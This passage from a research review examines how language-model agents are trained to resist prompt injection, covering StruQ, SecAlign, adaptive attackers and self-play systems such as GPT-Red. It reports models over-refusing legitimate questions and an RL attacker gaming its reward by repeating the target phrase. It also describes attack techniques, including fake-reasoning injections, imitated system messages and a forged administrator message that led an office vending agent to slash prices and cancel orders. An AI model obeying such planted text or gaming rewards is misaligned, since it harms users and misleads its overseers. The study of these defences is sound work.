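Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think a Go program might become fully robust if developers could find a large enough variety of attacks with less computing power. They also suggest updating the program while attackers are still learning to exploit it. All their attackers trained against a frozen copy, which gave them unlimited time to find its weaknesses. The newest KataGo they attacked dates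 from May 2024, so later versions may be more robust.

*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar result from attacking a neural network that helps correct errors in quantum computers. Adversarial training cut the original attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but a new attacker trained from scratch against the improved network found a different weak point.

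### What carries over to language

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) apply the main lesson from image classifiers to language models: training on a fixed set of attacks, or on weak ones, does not protect against attackers who adapt. They add that even optimising attacks during training has given meaningful robustness only against the kinds of attack used.

That limit is more serious for language. With images, a developer can define S in one line, such as "change each pixel value by at most 8", and safely assume that such a small change won't alter the correct label. Deceptive emails have no such definition, since small edits to a fake bank notice won't produce the contractor's request for an access key. A small edit can also change the right response. Adding "as you approved this morning" makes a request legitimate if the user did approve it. A developer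 can still sample attacks and train on them, but can't check whether they span everything an attacker might write, and that coverage mattered most in Wong and colleagues' experiments.

The worst attack is also harder to find in text than in images. Pixel values can change gradually, so PGD can follow the gradient and needs only a few steps. Text changes one word or word fragment at a time, and a small edit can have a large and unpredictable effect on the model. Nasr and colleagues note that one well-known method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to optimise a single attack passage of 20 word fragments. Simple programs beat people at finding adversarial images, but skilled people still regularly outdo automated attacks on language models. An automated attacker used in training may therefore miss attacks that a person would find.

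In this respect, an agent is more like KataGo than like an image classifier. The rules of Go define every legal move, but no one can list every strategy, so Tseng and colleagues had to train new attackers to find out which strategies still worked. An email agent's attackers have even more freedom, because no rules limit what they can write.

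## Language-model agents trained on fixed sets of attacks

The first developers who trained language models to resist prompt injection mostly prepared the attacks in advance, because searching for the most damaging text to plant in an email is slow. Their models withstood nearly all the handwritten attacks in public benchmarks, but adaptive attackers then got past the same models almost every time.

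### Separating instructions from data

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, because an instruction in a stranger's email can carry as much weight as one from the user. It proposes ranking the sources of instructions and training the model to follow the higher-ranked source when instructions conflict. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the first version, which had three levels. Its developers created examples of conflicting instructions and trained GPT-3.5 on them, first by having it imitate correct responses and then by reinforcement learning. OpenAI later used the hierarchy in GPT-4o mini.

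*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) used only two levels: the prompt, which the application's developer writes, and the data, which may come from anyone. Ordinary software puts reserved markers between the two and deletes any copies of them from the data, so an attacker cannot fake the boundary. The model then has to learn what the boundary means.

For this, Chen and colleagues took a standard collection of instructions, each with some data and a good answer, and altered about half of the examples:

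1. They left half of the examples as they were, so that the model would stay useful.
2. In a quarter, they added an unrelated instruction from elsewhere in the collection to the end of the data. A request for an omelette recipe might end with a question about the history of yoga.
3. In the last quarter, they put a fake answer before the added instruction, so that the first task seemed to be finished.

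The correct response always followed the original instruction. Because the added instructions were harmless, the model had to learn to ignore any instructions in the data rather than to spot malicious ones.

The test used 208 tasks with a planted instruction to print a fixed phrase. The best handwritten attack worked on 96% of tasks before training. Afterwards no handwritten attack worked on more than 2%, and the quality of ordinary answers hardly changed.

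Chen and colleagues also ran two automated attacks that tailor the planted text to each task. In TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), a language model drafts and revises the text. Training cut TAP's success rate from 97% to 9% on one model and from 100% to 36% on another. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which uses the model's gradients to build a string of gibberish, still worked 58% and 56% of the time on the trained models. The injections used in training were unrelated to the task, whereas 68% of the TAP injections against the trained models were closely related to it. This first StruQ paper concluded that the training did not seem to generalise fully to injections like these, a weakness that later attackers exploited.

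### Preferring one answer to another

*SecAlign* (2024) builds similar examples but gives the model two responses to each. The good response answers the user, and the bad one obeys the planted instruction. StruQ only makes the good response more likely, while SecAlign also makes the bad one less likely. It uses direct preference optimisation, which has this loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(good) / π₀(good)] − β log [π(bad) / π₀(bad)] )

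Here π is the probability that the model in training gives a response, π₀ is the probability that the original model gives it, σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how much changes from the original model count. At the start π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the good response twice as likely and the bad one a hundred times less likely, the loss falls to 0.46.

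*SecAlign* reports strong security even against optimised attacks that were not used in training, but does not present the method as a complete solution. It suggests tailoring the injections to the model at every training step, which would make the method similar to Mądry and colleagues' procedure for images.

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied SecAlign to a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and tested the trained model on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while reading material that contains planted commands. The attacks never succeeded, but the agent completed only 6.2% of its ordinary tasks, down from 59.8% before the training.

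The failure occurred because SecAlign always put the planted instructions at the end of the data, which taught the model to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the last instruction is often the user's own request, and the agent responded to it with an empty message. The agent therefore looked perfectly secure when judged by attack success rate alone.

Chen and colleagues fixed this by putting about half of the planted instructions at the start of the data. With nothing else changed, the share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 15.5% to 84.5%, while the attack success rate rose only from 0% to 1.9%. They also had the original model write the training responses. When GPT-5 wrote them instead, the trained model completed only 57.7% of tasks and 7.7% of attacks succeeded, perhaps because the model was learning GPT-5's style as well as the rule.

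The finished model, Meta-SecAlign, had learned more than a rule about position. Its training data contained no agent tasks, yet the attack success rate on a second agent benchmark fell from 53.8% to 0.5%. When Chen and colleagues hid several injections inside news articles, the untrained model followed them 52.9% of the time and Meta-SecAlign never did. Meta-SecAlign was also better at paraphrasing commands without obeying them, which suggests it had not simply learned to ignore commands.

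### Other shortcuts

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts by testing trained models on harmless text only. In one experiment, they put two unrelated exam questions in the same prompt and counted how often each model refused to answer them.

| Model | Refused the first question | Refused the second question |
|---|---|---|
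| Llama 3, untrained | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, untrained | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

Both questions were legitimate, so the second should have been refused about as often as the first. When a prompt contained five questions, a StruQ model was less likely to answer each question than the one before it.

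The evidence for other shortcuts is weaker. Li and colleagues tested 113 harmless prompts that contained words common in attacks. Llama 3 rejected 8 of them without defensive training, 14 with StruQ and 18 with SecAlign. Mistral with SecAlign rejected none. Separate filters, which screen text before it reaches the model, rejected many more. One rejected 53.9% of the prompts, but only 23.8% after the suspicious words were removed. The trained models also did worse on science and mathematics questions, which Li and colleagues attribute to unfamiliar topics. But they did not compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones, so the training may instead have damaged the models' reasoning.

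These experiments show legitimate requests failing rather than attacks succeeding, but they also show that a model can score well on a fixed attack set for the wrong reason. A developer who measured only how often attacks succeeded would not have found the position shortcut in either model family.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (USENIX Security 2026), Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They used four kinds of attacker, all of which repeatedly propose text, test how well it works, and revise the best attempts.

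The gradient-based attacker calculates which changes to the text should help, and Nasr and colleagues used it on only one defence. The reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model that gets five tries per session, and its weights are updated according to the results. The search attacker uses one language model to rewrite earlier attempts and another to grade them from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries. The human attackers were more than 500 people who entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

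The attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. Three of the defences relied on training:

- The reinforcement-learning attacker beat StruQ in every case tried, often by imitating a system message. This attacker had at first found a way to get a high score without a real attack, by repeating the target phrase until the model echoed it, so Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand.
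- Meta-SecAlign had allowed about 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The search attacker succeeded in 96% of scenarios.
- Circuit Breakers applies a similar idea to jailbreaks, training a model on adversarial examples that its developers generate with simple rules and optimisation. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded against it 100% of the time on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

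The other nine defences added instructions to the prompt, filtered text or used a hidden test to detect tampering. The search attacker still succeeded in 71% of scenarios against the most resistant filter.

The AgentDojo results also show how much effort the search attacker needed. This table covers models with no extra defence around them. Meta-SecAlign is the same Llama model after training.

| Model | Success of one fixed attack | Success of the search attacker | Median queries to first success |
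|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

The training more than doubled the median number of queries needed to break Meta-SecAlign, but the new median of 37 is still very low. These medians exclude scenarios where the attacker never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the training offers essentially no protection against adaptive attackers. That is fair for an attacker who can try dozens of times, but one with only one or two tries would probably do much worse against Meta-SecAlign than against the original Llama.

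People did better than the automated search on the 29 scenarios that both attempted. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people because it pools everyone who tried a scenario but counts only a single run of the search. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, only slightly more than the search, and the other two had lower success rates than the search.

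### Were the attackers too strong?

A defender could object that few real attackers have these advantages. The reinforcement-learning attacker received the method section of each defence's paper and ran 32 sessions per task. Against StruQ, its score was based on the probability that the model would produce the target phrase, which an outsider often cannot see. The human participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, whereas a criminal who emails a stranger's agent may learn only whether the attack succeeded.

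Most individual attempts also failed. In one of the competition's challenges, fewer than 1% of submissions worked against GPT-5 Mini. An email provider that blocked senders after a few suspicious messages could therefore stop an attacker before any attempt succeeded.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to find out whether the defences work, not how much effort it takes to break them. They think a defence that can be broken with a day's computing on ordinary hardware should not count as secure. Their results also weaken the objection in Meta-SecAlign's case. Its weights are public, so an attacker can practise on a private copy with full feedback and send only the finished message. The participants in the competition did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. The objection is stronger for a commercial agent whose provider can limit and monitor queries,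 because the effort an attack requires then becomes part of the defence.

Meta-SecAlign's developers agree that it remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks. In their test, the GCG attack succeeded against the 70B model 47.1% of the time, down from 98.1% before training. Their tasks differed from those in AgentDojo, but the gap between 47.1% and 96% suggests that developers who test one adaptive attack can still underestimate another.

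Newer models have the same problem. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that evolves its methods over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With their default safety settings on, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all the secrets within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer but also revealed them all.

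### What stronger training attacks did for Gemini

StruQ and Meta-SecAlign used simple attacks for training, so their failure doesn't show whether training on stronger ones would work better. Google DeepMind's training of Gemini 2.5 is the best evidence on that question. Shi and colleagues optimised attacks against the earlier Gemini 2.0, then had a language model rewrite the successful ones for new situations, producing many thousands of examples.

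After training, they ran three automated attacks on the new model. TAP revises ordinary sentences. Actor-critic does too, but also has access to the probability that the target will make the malicious tool call. Beam search adds random fragments of text and keeps those that make the call more likely. The table gives the share of test conversations in which the best injection from each attack stole a passport number.

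| Tool and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

The success rate fell in all six cases, by an average of 47 percentage points. Some of the resistance carried over to the calendar tool, which was not in the training data, but very little of the resistance to TAP did.

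It is harder to interpret why beam search almost stopped working. Gemini 2.5 may have learned to ignore gibberish, or the training may have removed the signal that guides the search, much as gradient masking does in image classifiers. Shi and colleagues suspected something similar when they tested eight other defences on Gemini 2.0. In 8 of 24 comparisons, attacks optimised against the defended model did worse than attacks carried over from the undefended one. An adaptive attack can fail because its search got stuck, so developers need to run both kinds.

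The training did not noticeably reduce Gemini's general ability. At launch, the trained model matched other top models on LMArena, a public leaderboard. This is the main evidence that a developer can train a leading commercial model against attacks without making it worse at ordinary work. This may be partly because Shi and colleagues used the model's own responses as training examples, as was done for Meta-SecAlign. They got the safe responses by adding a warning to the prompt.

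The study can't isolate the effect of the adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 differed from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways and Shi and colleagues do not report results for a version of 2.5 without the training. The other changes alone probably don't explain the improvement, because they had found that more capable Gemini models were not generally more robust and were sometimes easier to attack. The evaluation also used the same attack methods as the training. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that any protection against unknown methods is impossible to quantify.

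Nasr and colleagues report a 100% success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro, much higher than the rates above for the smaller Flash version. But their attacker could write new text for each scenario, much like an attack on a chosen victim. Shi and colleagues' attacker had to find one message that worked across hundreds of conversations, which is closer to a mass mailing.

In the calendar test, training also protected the agent less than a warning in the prompt not to reveal private information. When the prompt included the warning, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The warning would interfere when the user wants the agent to share something private, and Shi and colleagues suspect that it works best in simple tests like theirs. They recommend using training as one of several defenses.

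### Why a fixed set leaves gaps

Training on a fixed set changes Mądry and colleagues' formula. The developer draws the attack δ from a list and no longer searches for the worst one:

min over θ of E [ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with δ drawn from a fixed list

Once a model handles every attack in its fixed training set, its loss is close to the minimum and further training teaches it little, even if other attacks still work. *LocalAlign* (2026) makes this criticism of StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, which train on templates or handwritten injections and don't search for text that raises the model's loss.

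*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that models trained on fixed sets of attacks learn what injections look like and do not check whether an action serves the user's task. An attacker can then pursue the same goal with an injection that looks different. For example, a model that has learned to reject commands may accept the same request as part of a first-person account of work in progress, which contains no command.

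One remedy is to add attacks from an automated attacker to the fixed set. He et al. tried this on a small model, Qwen3-4B, using an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. Because the attacker was rewarded only for success, it kept producing variations of whatever worked, and most of its attacks followed just two templates.

The table compares the original model with two trained versions. The second version also learned to reason, before each action, about whether the action followed from the user's request.

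| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of unseen fixed attacks | Success of a search attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.9% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| Trained on fixed and generated attacks | 49.5% | 19.6% | 40.0% |
| The same, with reasoning | 54.6% | 4.2% | 27.5% |

The training helped against unseen attacks on average, but one family of attacks became more successful, rising from 25.7% to 30.7%, and the model became worse at ordinary tasks. Adding the reasoning step improved all three measures without adding new kinds of attack, so the effect of training depends on what the model learns to check as well as which attacks it sees. The search attacker was tested on only 40 scenarios, chosen because they were vulnerable, so its last two figures differ by five successes.

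He and colleagues then tried to make the training attacks more varied. A language model described the trick behind each successful attack, and the system collected these tricks in a dictionary. The attacker earned an extra reward for attacks the dictionary could not explain. Rewording an old attack earned little of this reward, because the underlying trick was already in the dictionary.

To test this, they divided the attacker's training into five phases, trained a new defender on the attacks from each phase, and tested each defender on a family of attacks kept out of training. Without the extra reward, the success rate of these held-out attacks rose from 20% in the first phase to 25% in the last. With the extra reward, it fell from 50% to 20%. The trend supports the idea that variety helps, but the final rates differed by only five percentage points, and the run with the extra reward started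 with a much higher attack success rate.

The complete method, RETA, combines varied attacks, reasoning about the user's task, and rewards for both resisting the attack and finishing the task. In tests by He and colleagues on two small models, each of six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time, and the averages were 2.9% and 3.8%. RETA collects its attacks from a frozen, undefended model before it trains the defender, so this is still training on a fixed set. Training on a set that covers many tricks, and rewarding the right behaviour, can apparently work far better than training on StruQ's or Meta-SecAlign's templates.

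Those results come from automated attacks run by RETA's own developers. Meta-SecAlign also looked strong until outsiders attacked it, and human attackers have not tested RETA. The attacker used to train RETA never faced the trained defender, so it could not look for weaknesses that the training left or created. Finding those during training requires an attacker that keeps learning as the defender improves.

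## Attackers and defenders trained together

In self-play training, an attacker model and a defender model learn at the same time, each from its results against the other. Once the defender resists one kind of attack, the attacker stops earning rewards for it and has to find another. Mądry and colleagues trained image classifiers in a similar way, but they used a gradient method to find attacks instead of a language model. Self-play has worked better than training against a fixed attacker. But outside researchers have trained their own attackers against agents that OpenAI had hardened partly through self-play, and in some tests those attackers still succeeded most of the time.

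### One round of self-play

OpenAI used self-play to train its automated attacker, GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues describe the steps, which would look like this for an email agent:

1. Choose a task, such as summarising the week's mail, and a defender model to carry it out.
2. Choose where the attacker may write, such as the body of one email, and a goal, such as getting the agent to send a password to an outside address.
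3. Let the attacker draft a message, try it on the defender, read the result and revise. The attacker then submits a final version, and the practice runs no longer count.
4. Check that the attack is valid. It earns nothing if it changes something a real outsider could not reach.
5. Put the final message in the chosen place and let the defender carry on from there.
6. Reward the attacker if the defender carried out the planted goal. Reward the defender for resisting and for finishing the user's task.
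7. Adjust both models to make the behaviour that earned rewards more likely, then start again with another task.

The rules for winning need careful design, because an attacker will also find ways to win that teach the defender nothing useful. In one OpenAI exercise, the defender had instructions not to use special symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the automatic grader counted the Chinese characters as a violation.

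The rewards also have to discourage over-refusal. In *AgentSafeEvo*, the defender gets +1 for acting safely or −1 for acting unsafely, and another +1 or −1 depending on whether it completes the legitimate part of the task. An agent that ignores the whole inbox scores 0, while one that ignores only the attack and finishes the summary scores 2. The defender faces each attack several times, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average score.

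An attack that always works is ideal for the attacker but a poor lesson for the defender. The training method compares the defender's attempts at the same task and makes the better ones more likely. If the agent scores −2 on all four attempts, no attempt is better than the others and it learns nothing. If it scores 2, 2, −2 and −2, it can learn from the two good attempts. *AgentSafeEvo* therefore gives more weight to attacks with mixed results:

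weight = 1 + λ × (spread of this attack's scores − average spread) / (largest difference from the average spread)

The spread is the standard deviation of the scores, which is 0 for the attack that always works and 2 for the mixed one. If these are the only two attacks, the average spread is 1, so their weights are 1 − λ and 1 + λ. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much the weights differ.

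An attacker that never succeeds has the same problem, since it has no good attempts to learn from. In *AgentSafeEvo*, the attacker therefore first imitates examples that a stronger model wrote.

Some systems use one model for both roles, such as Self-RedTeam, an earlier project cited in *AgentSafeEvo*, which trained a model to write jailbreaks and to resist them. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that outsiders cannot use its attacking skill. This seems sensible, because such skill carries over to other developers' models. The *AgentSafeEvo* attacker practised only against a small Qwen model, but self-play raised its success rate from 12.3% to 22.5% against GPT-5 and from 43.7% to 80.7% against Llama 3.3 70B.

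### Going in circles and getting stuck

An attacker and an agent that train only against each other's latest version can cycle through the same strategies, as Dalvi and colleagues' spammer and filter did. While the agent learns to resist a new trick, it forgets how to handle an old one, and the attacker switches back to the old trick.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* by saving a copy of the attacker at every stage of training. Their system, ARLAS, picks a saved attacker at random for each of the agent's practice tasks, so the agent continues to face old attacks. The attacker practises only against the newest agent, so it gains nothing from attacks that work only on older versions. One drawback is that the newest attacker is used in a shrinking share of the agent's practice tasks, only about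 one in ten by the tenth stage.

The ARLAS agents did small tasks on web pages while the attacker tried to get them to reveal the user's personal data. On new web tasks, the ARLAS version of Google's Gemma 3 12B was safer than versions trained by the other methods in the study, whichever method had produced the attacker. On AgentDojo, where both the tasks and the attacks were unfamiliar, the benefit was much smaller.

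| Training given to Gemma 3 12B | Attack success on AgentDojo | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 24.4% |
| ARLAS | 5.4% | 25.8% |
| ARLAS without the saved attackers | 6.6% | 23.5% |
| Training against an attacker that never learns | 6.5% | 25.7% |
| SPAG, an older self-play method | 5.4% | 26.2% |

Removing the saved attackers eliminated the improvement, which suggests that they helped. But the differences in attack success are only about one percentage point, and SPAG, which doesn't use saved attackers, did as well as ARLAS. With Qwen3 14B, which was already hard to fool, ARLAS lowered the attack success rate only from 1.6% to 1.4%.

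An attacker can also get stuck rewording one trick, as He and colleagues' attacker did. Wallace and colleagues often saw this when they trained an attacker against a single defender. They got more varied attacks by using many defenders with different strengths, which pushed the attacker to look for each one's weakness. In an early run with nine defenders, attacks that beat one defender did not always work on the others, so the attacker had not simply learned one trick that beat them all.

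They also tested for forgetting by pitting attackers from each stage of training against defenders from each stage. Later attackers were almost always better against every defender, including the early ones, so they had not forgotten their earlier tricks.

### A frozen attacker and a learning one

*AgentSafeEvo* provides the clearest evidence that the attacker needs to keep learning. It compares two ways of training the same small agent, Qwen3-8B. Both start with the same attacker, which writes new attacks throughout training. The attacker stays frozen in one version and learns from its results along with the defender in the other. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on three benchmarks and a harm score from a fourth. Lower is better on all four.

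| Benchmark | Untrained agent | Frozen attacker | Learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 49.1% | 31.0% | 17.8% |
| MCP Security Bench | 60.4% | 38.6% | 31.3% |
| AgentDojo | 22.2% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| AgentHarm (harm score) | 50.4 | 30.0 | 6.5 |

Training an agent against a learning attacker instead of a frozen one cuts successful attacks by more than 40% on Agent-SafetyBench, but adds almost nothing to the agent's resistance on AgentDojo. AgentDojo's fixed attacks leave little room for improvement, because training against the frozen attacker already stops most of them. Even there, the agent finished more of its ordinary work while under attack, 66.5% of tasks compared with 61.4%.

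The benchmarks also measure different things. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests, and Agent-SafetyBench covers many kinds of unsafe behaviour. AgentDojo and MCP Security Bench, which tests attacks hidden in an agent's tools, come closer to measuring whether outsiders can deceive an agent. On those two, the learning attacker lowered the success rate by only 0.5 and 7.4 percentage points.

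Some of the improvement came from giving more weight to attacks with mixed results, which the full method does in addition to training the attacker. Without this weighting, the success rate on Agent-SafetyBench was 22.9%, so the learning attacker alone accounts for about 8 of the 13 percentage points gained there. It accounts for almost 6 of the 7 points gained on MCP Security Bench.

*AgentSafeEvo* also pairs attackers and defenders from different stages, using 100 scenarios kept out of training. The initial attacker succeeded 55.8% of the time against the original defender. The final attacker succeeded 92.6% of the time against the original defender and 49.8% against the final one. Both models had therefore improved greatly, even though the success rate between models from the same stage changed little.

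In ARLAS, the attacker improved faster than the agent. When Wang and colleagues paired attackers and agents from the same stage of training, attacks succeeded more often in later pairs than in earlier ones.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

GPT-Red applies the same idea on a much larger scale. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used about as much computing power as it had for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest documented safety training run.

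Most of the practice tasks were ones OpenAI already used to train its models, such as browsing, reading email, calling software functions and writing code, with an attacker added. As OpenAI trains its agents to do new kinds of work, it can add attacks on that work in the same way.

During training, GPT-Red could change one tool response, such as a search result or an email, or a few unimportant files. It usually saw the user's latest message and the original text it was replacing. It could test drafts on the defender a limited number of times, and sometimes saw everything the defender did in response. In a separate experiment with another attacker model, revising a draft after each test worked better than sending the same number of unrelated drafts.

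These rules give GPT-Red more feedback than most scammers get, but they also limit how it can attack. A scammer posing as a contractor could send friendly messages for a week before asking for an access key, while GPT-Red usually had to succeed with one piece of text in one place.

Early in training, GPT-Red mostly told the defender to ignore its instructions. Later it learned to imitate the defender's private reasoning, so that the defender mistook a planted instruction for its own conclusion. These fake-reasoning attacks worked on a wide range of models.

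OpenAI then had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in a copy of a 2025 red-teaming competition. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human competitors. Wallace and colleagues caution that this does not make GPT-Red better in general, because people may think of kinds of attack that it would not find.

GPT-Red also attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red sent the agent a message with forged details that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator. The agent then cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered another item worth over $100 and offered it for 50 cents, and cancelled a customer's order. The attack relied on a false identity, so automated attackers can discover some forms of social engineering as well as planted commands.

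### How GPT-5.6 did in OpenAI's tests

After GPT-Red finished training, OpenAI used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. GPT-Red was no longer learning, so it did not adapt to GPT-5.6 during that training. In this respect, GPT-5.6's training was closer to RETA's, though its attacker was stronger and had learned from a range of earlier models. The attacker and defender adapt to each other mainly from one release to the next.

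The largest improvement was against fake-reasoning attacks: GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. In a new exercise based on the 2025 competition, GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded less than 4% of the time, and none of the human attacks from the original competition worked. OpenAI also reports that the training did not reduce the model's ordinary abilities, and it checked separately for over-refusal.

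Other tests used attacks that had already worked on other models. For one, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept one dataset from each area of work out of training, along with all agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. Grading errors account for some of the failures, since they sometimes make a perfect score impossible.

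A developer could report that the same model resisted more than 96% of attacks or, on the hardest of these tests, not much more than half. The higher figure covers all GPT-Red's attempts in the exercise, many of which were probably weak, while the lower one covers attacks chosen because they had worked before. The lower figure may better indicate the risk from a determined attacker, who would also select messages that work.

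### Whether the cycle keeps itself going

OpenAI calls this process a "flywheel". A strong attacker helps train a more robust model, which gives the next attacker a harder opponent to learn from. If this continues, automated training could keep pace as agents take on new tasks and attackers gain better tools.

Wallace and colleagues report that each new model so far has resisted GPT-Red better than the one before. They also ran a smaller experiment that compared self-play with training against two kinds of frozen attacker, one of which could test its drafts on the defender. Self-play improved the defender's resistance fastest and gave the best final result on attacks kept out of training. Together with the *AgentSafeEvo* results, this is good evidence that the attacker's learning helps the defender.

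However, most of the evidence about GPT-5.6 comes from OpenAI's own attackers. GPT-Red supplied attacks for training and then ran the new exercise. OpenAI's attackers also produced five of the six benchmarks that test whether a user can override the developer's instructions. GPT-Red's lower success rates could mean that OpenAI's models have become harder to deceive in general, or that they have learned to recognise how GPT-Red writes. KataGo learned to beat each attacker it trained against, yet new attackers still beat it with versions of the same trick.

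The human attacks are independent of GPT-Red, but they date from 2025 and do not adapt. Such sets are no longer very informative about leading models. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on its models from that August, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 on a set of known injections. The older GPT-5.3 Instant had already scored 0.998.

GPT-Red has also had less training with images and with attacks that develop over several messages, so GPT-5.6 may be weaker against both. Patient scammers have good reason to spread an attack over several messages.

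A more robust model may not be a better opponent for training the next attacker. If the model resists nearly everything, the attacker has hardly any successes to learn from. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Climbing the Hill* when they used existing methods to train small attackers directly against two GPT-5.6 models. The attackers never succeeded, so they learned nothing. The problem should be less severe for OpenAI, which can start from a much stronger attacker and practise on a range of older models.

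### Attacks from outside OpenAI

Yin and colleagues at Penn State and Purdue found a way around the problem and ran the best independent test of GPT-5.6 so far. Their attacker, a model with only 4 billion parameters, succeeded far more often than GPT-Red had in OpenAI's tests. The table compares their results with the figures for planted attacks from OpenAI's August 2026 update, as reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

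| Model | OpenAI's tests, per attempt | Yin and colleagues, per attempt | Yin and colleagues, within ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | – | 21.4% | 47.3% |

The two sets of tests used different tasks, so the size of the gap is not a precise measure. But the order of the models also changed, with Luna slightly more resistant than Terra in OpenAI's tests and much less resistant in those by Yin and colleagues. Their main results do not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI called its most robust model at release.

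Part of the explanation may be that the attackers were trained against different models. GPT-Red had trained on models up to GPT-5.5, whereas Yin and colleagues trained their attacker directly on Luna and Terra. A version of GPT-Red trained on GPT-5.6 might do just as well as their attacker. If so, OpenAI's figures measure how well GPT-5.6 resists an attacker trained on its predecessors, and they will go out of date as soon as someone trains an attacker on GPT-5.6.

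The attacker also succeeded on kinds of tasks and against models that it had not trained on. It trained on tasks from GitHub, a site for sharing code, and never against GPT-6 Luna, a later OpenAI model. Within ten tries against Luna, it still succeeded in 97.0% of everyday tasks and 87.8% of shopping tasks. It had also never trained against SecOPD, an open model whose developers had trained it to withstand adaptive attacks. Within ten tries it succeeded 87.1% of the time against SecOPD, while a standard handwritten attack succeeded 3.6% of the time.

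Yin and colleagues also tested whether an attacker still works after the target model is updated. They trained their attacker further against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, which raised its success rate within ten tries from 35.5% to 82.3%. Used unchanged against Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta had described as more resistant to prompt injection, it still succeeded 73.9% of the time. The update gave only a little protection against an attacker already trained on the old version.

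Other outside tests support OpenAI's claim that its models have improved. In *Divide and Inject* (2026), attacks succeeded less often against GPT-5.6 Luna than against GPT-5.1. The rate fell from 66.7% to 37.0% for email, from 44.4% to 7.4% for GitHub and from 37.0% to 0% for the messaging service Slack. The percentages are consistent with only nine cases for each kind of attack, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the improvement is large in all three settings.

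*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red. The original injections succeeded against GPT-5.5 on 0.49% of 1,024 web tasks. When the attacker could revise them, with up to 64 attempts per task, the success rate rose to 65.2%. Five of the other models had higher rates, from 78.8% to 95.4%, while Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had a lower rate of 30.7%.

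Attack success also depended on the attacker's goal. Attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded 81.4% of the time when the goal was only to change the agent's answer, but 28.5% of the time when the goal was to make the agent change something in an application. The lower figure is more relevant to an agent that can spend money or delete files, and it is still high.

### New attackers against old agents

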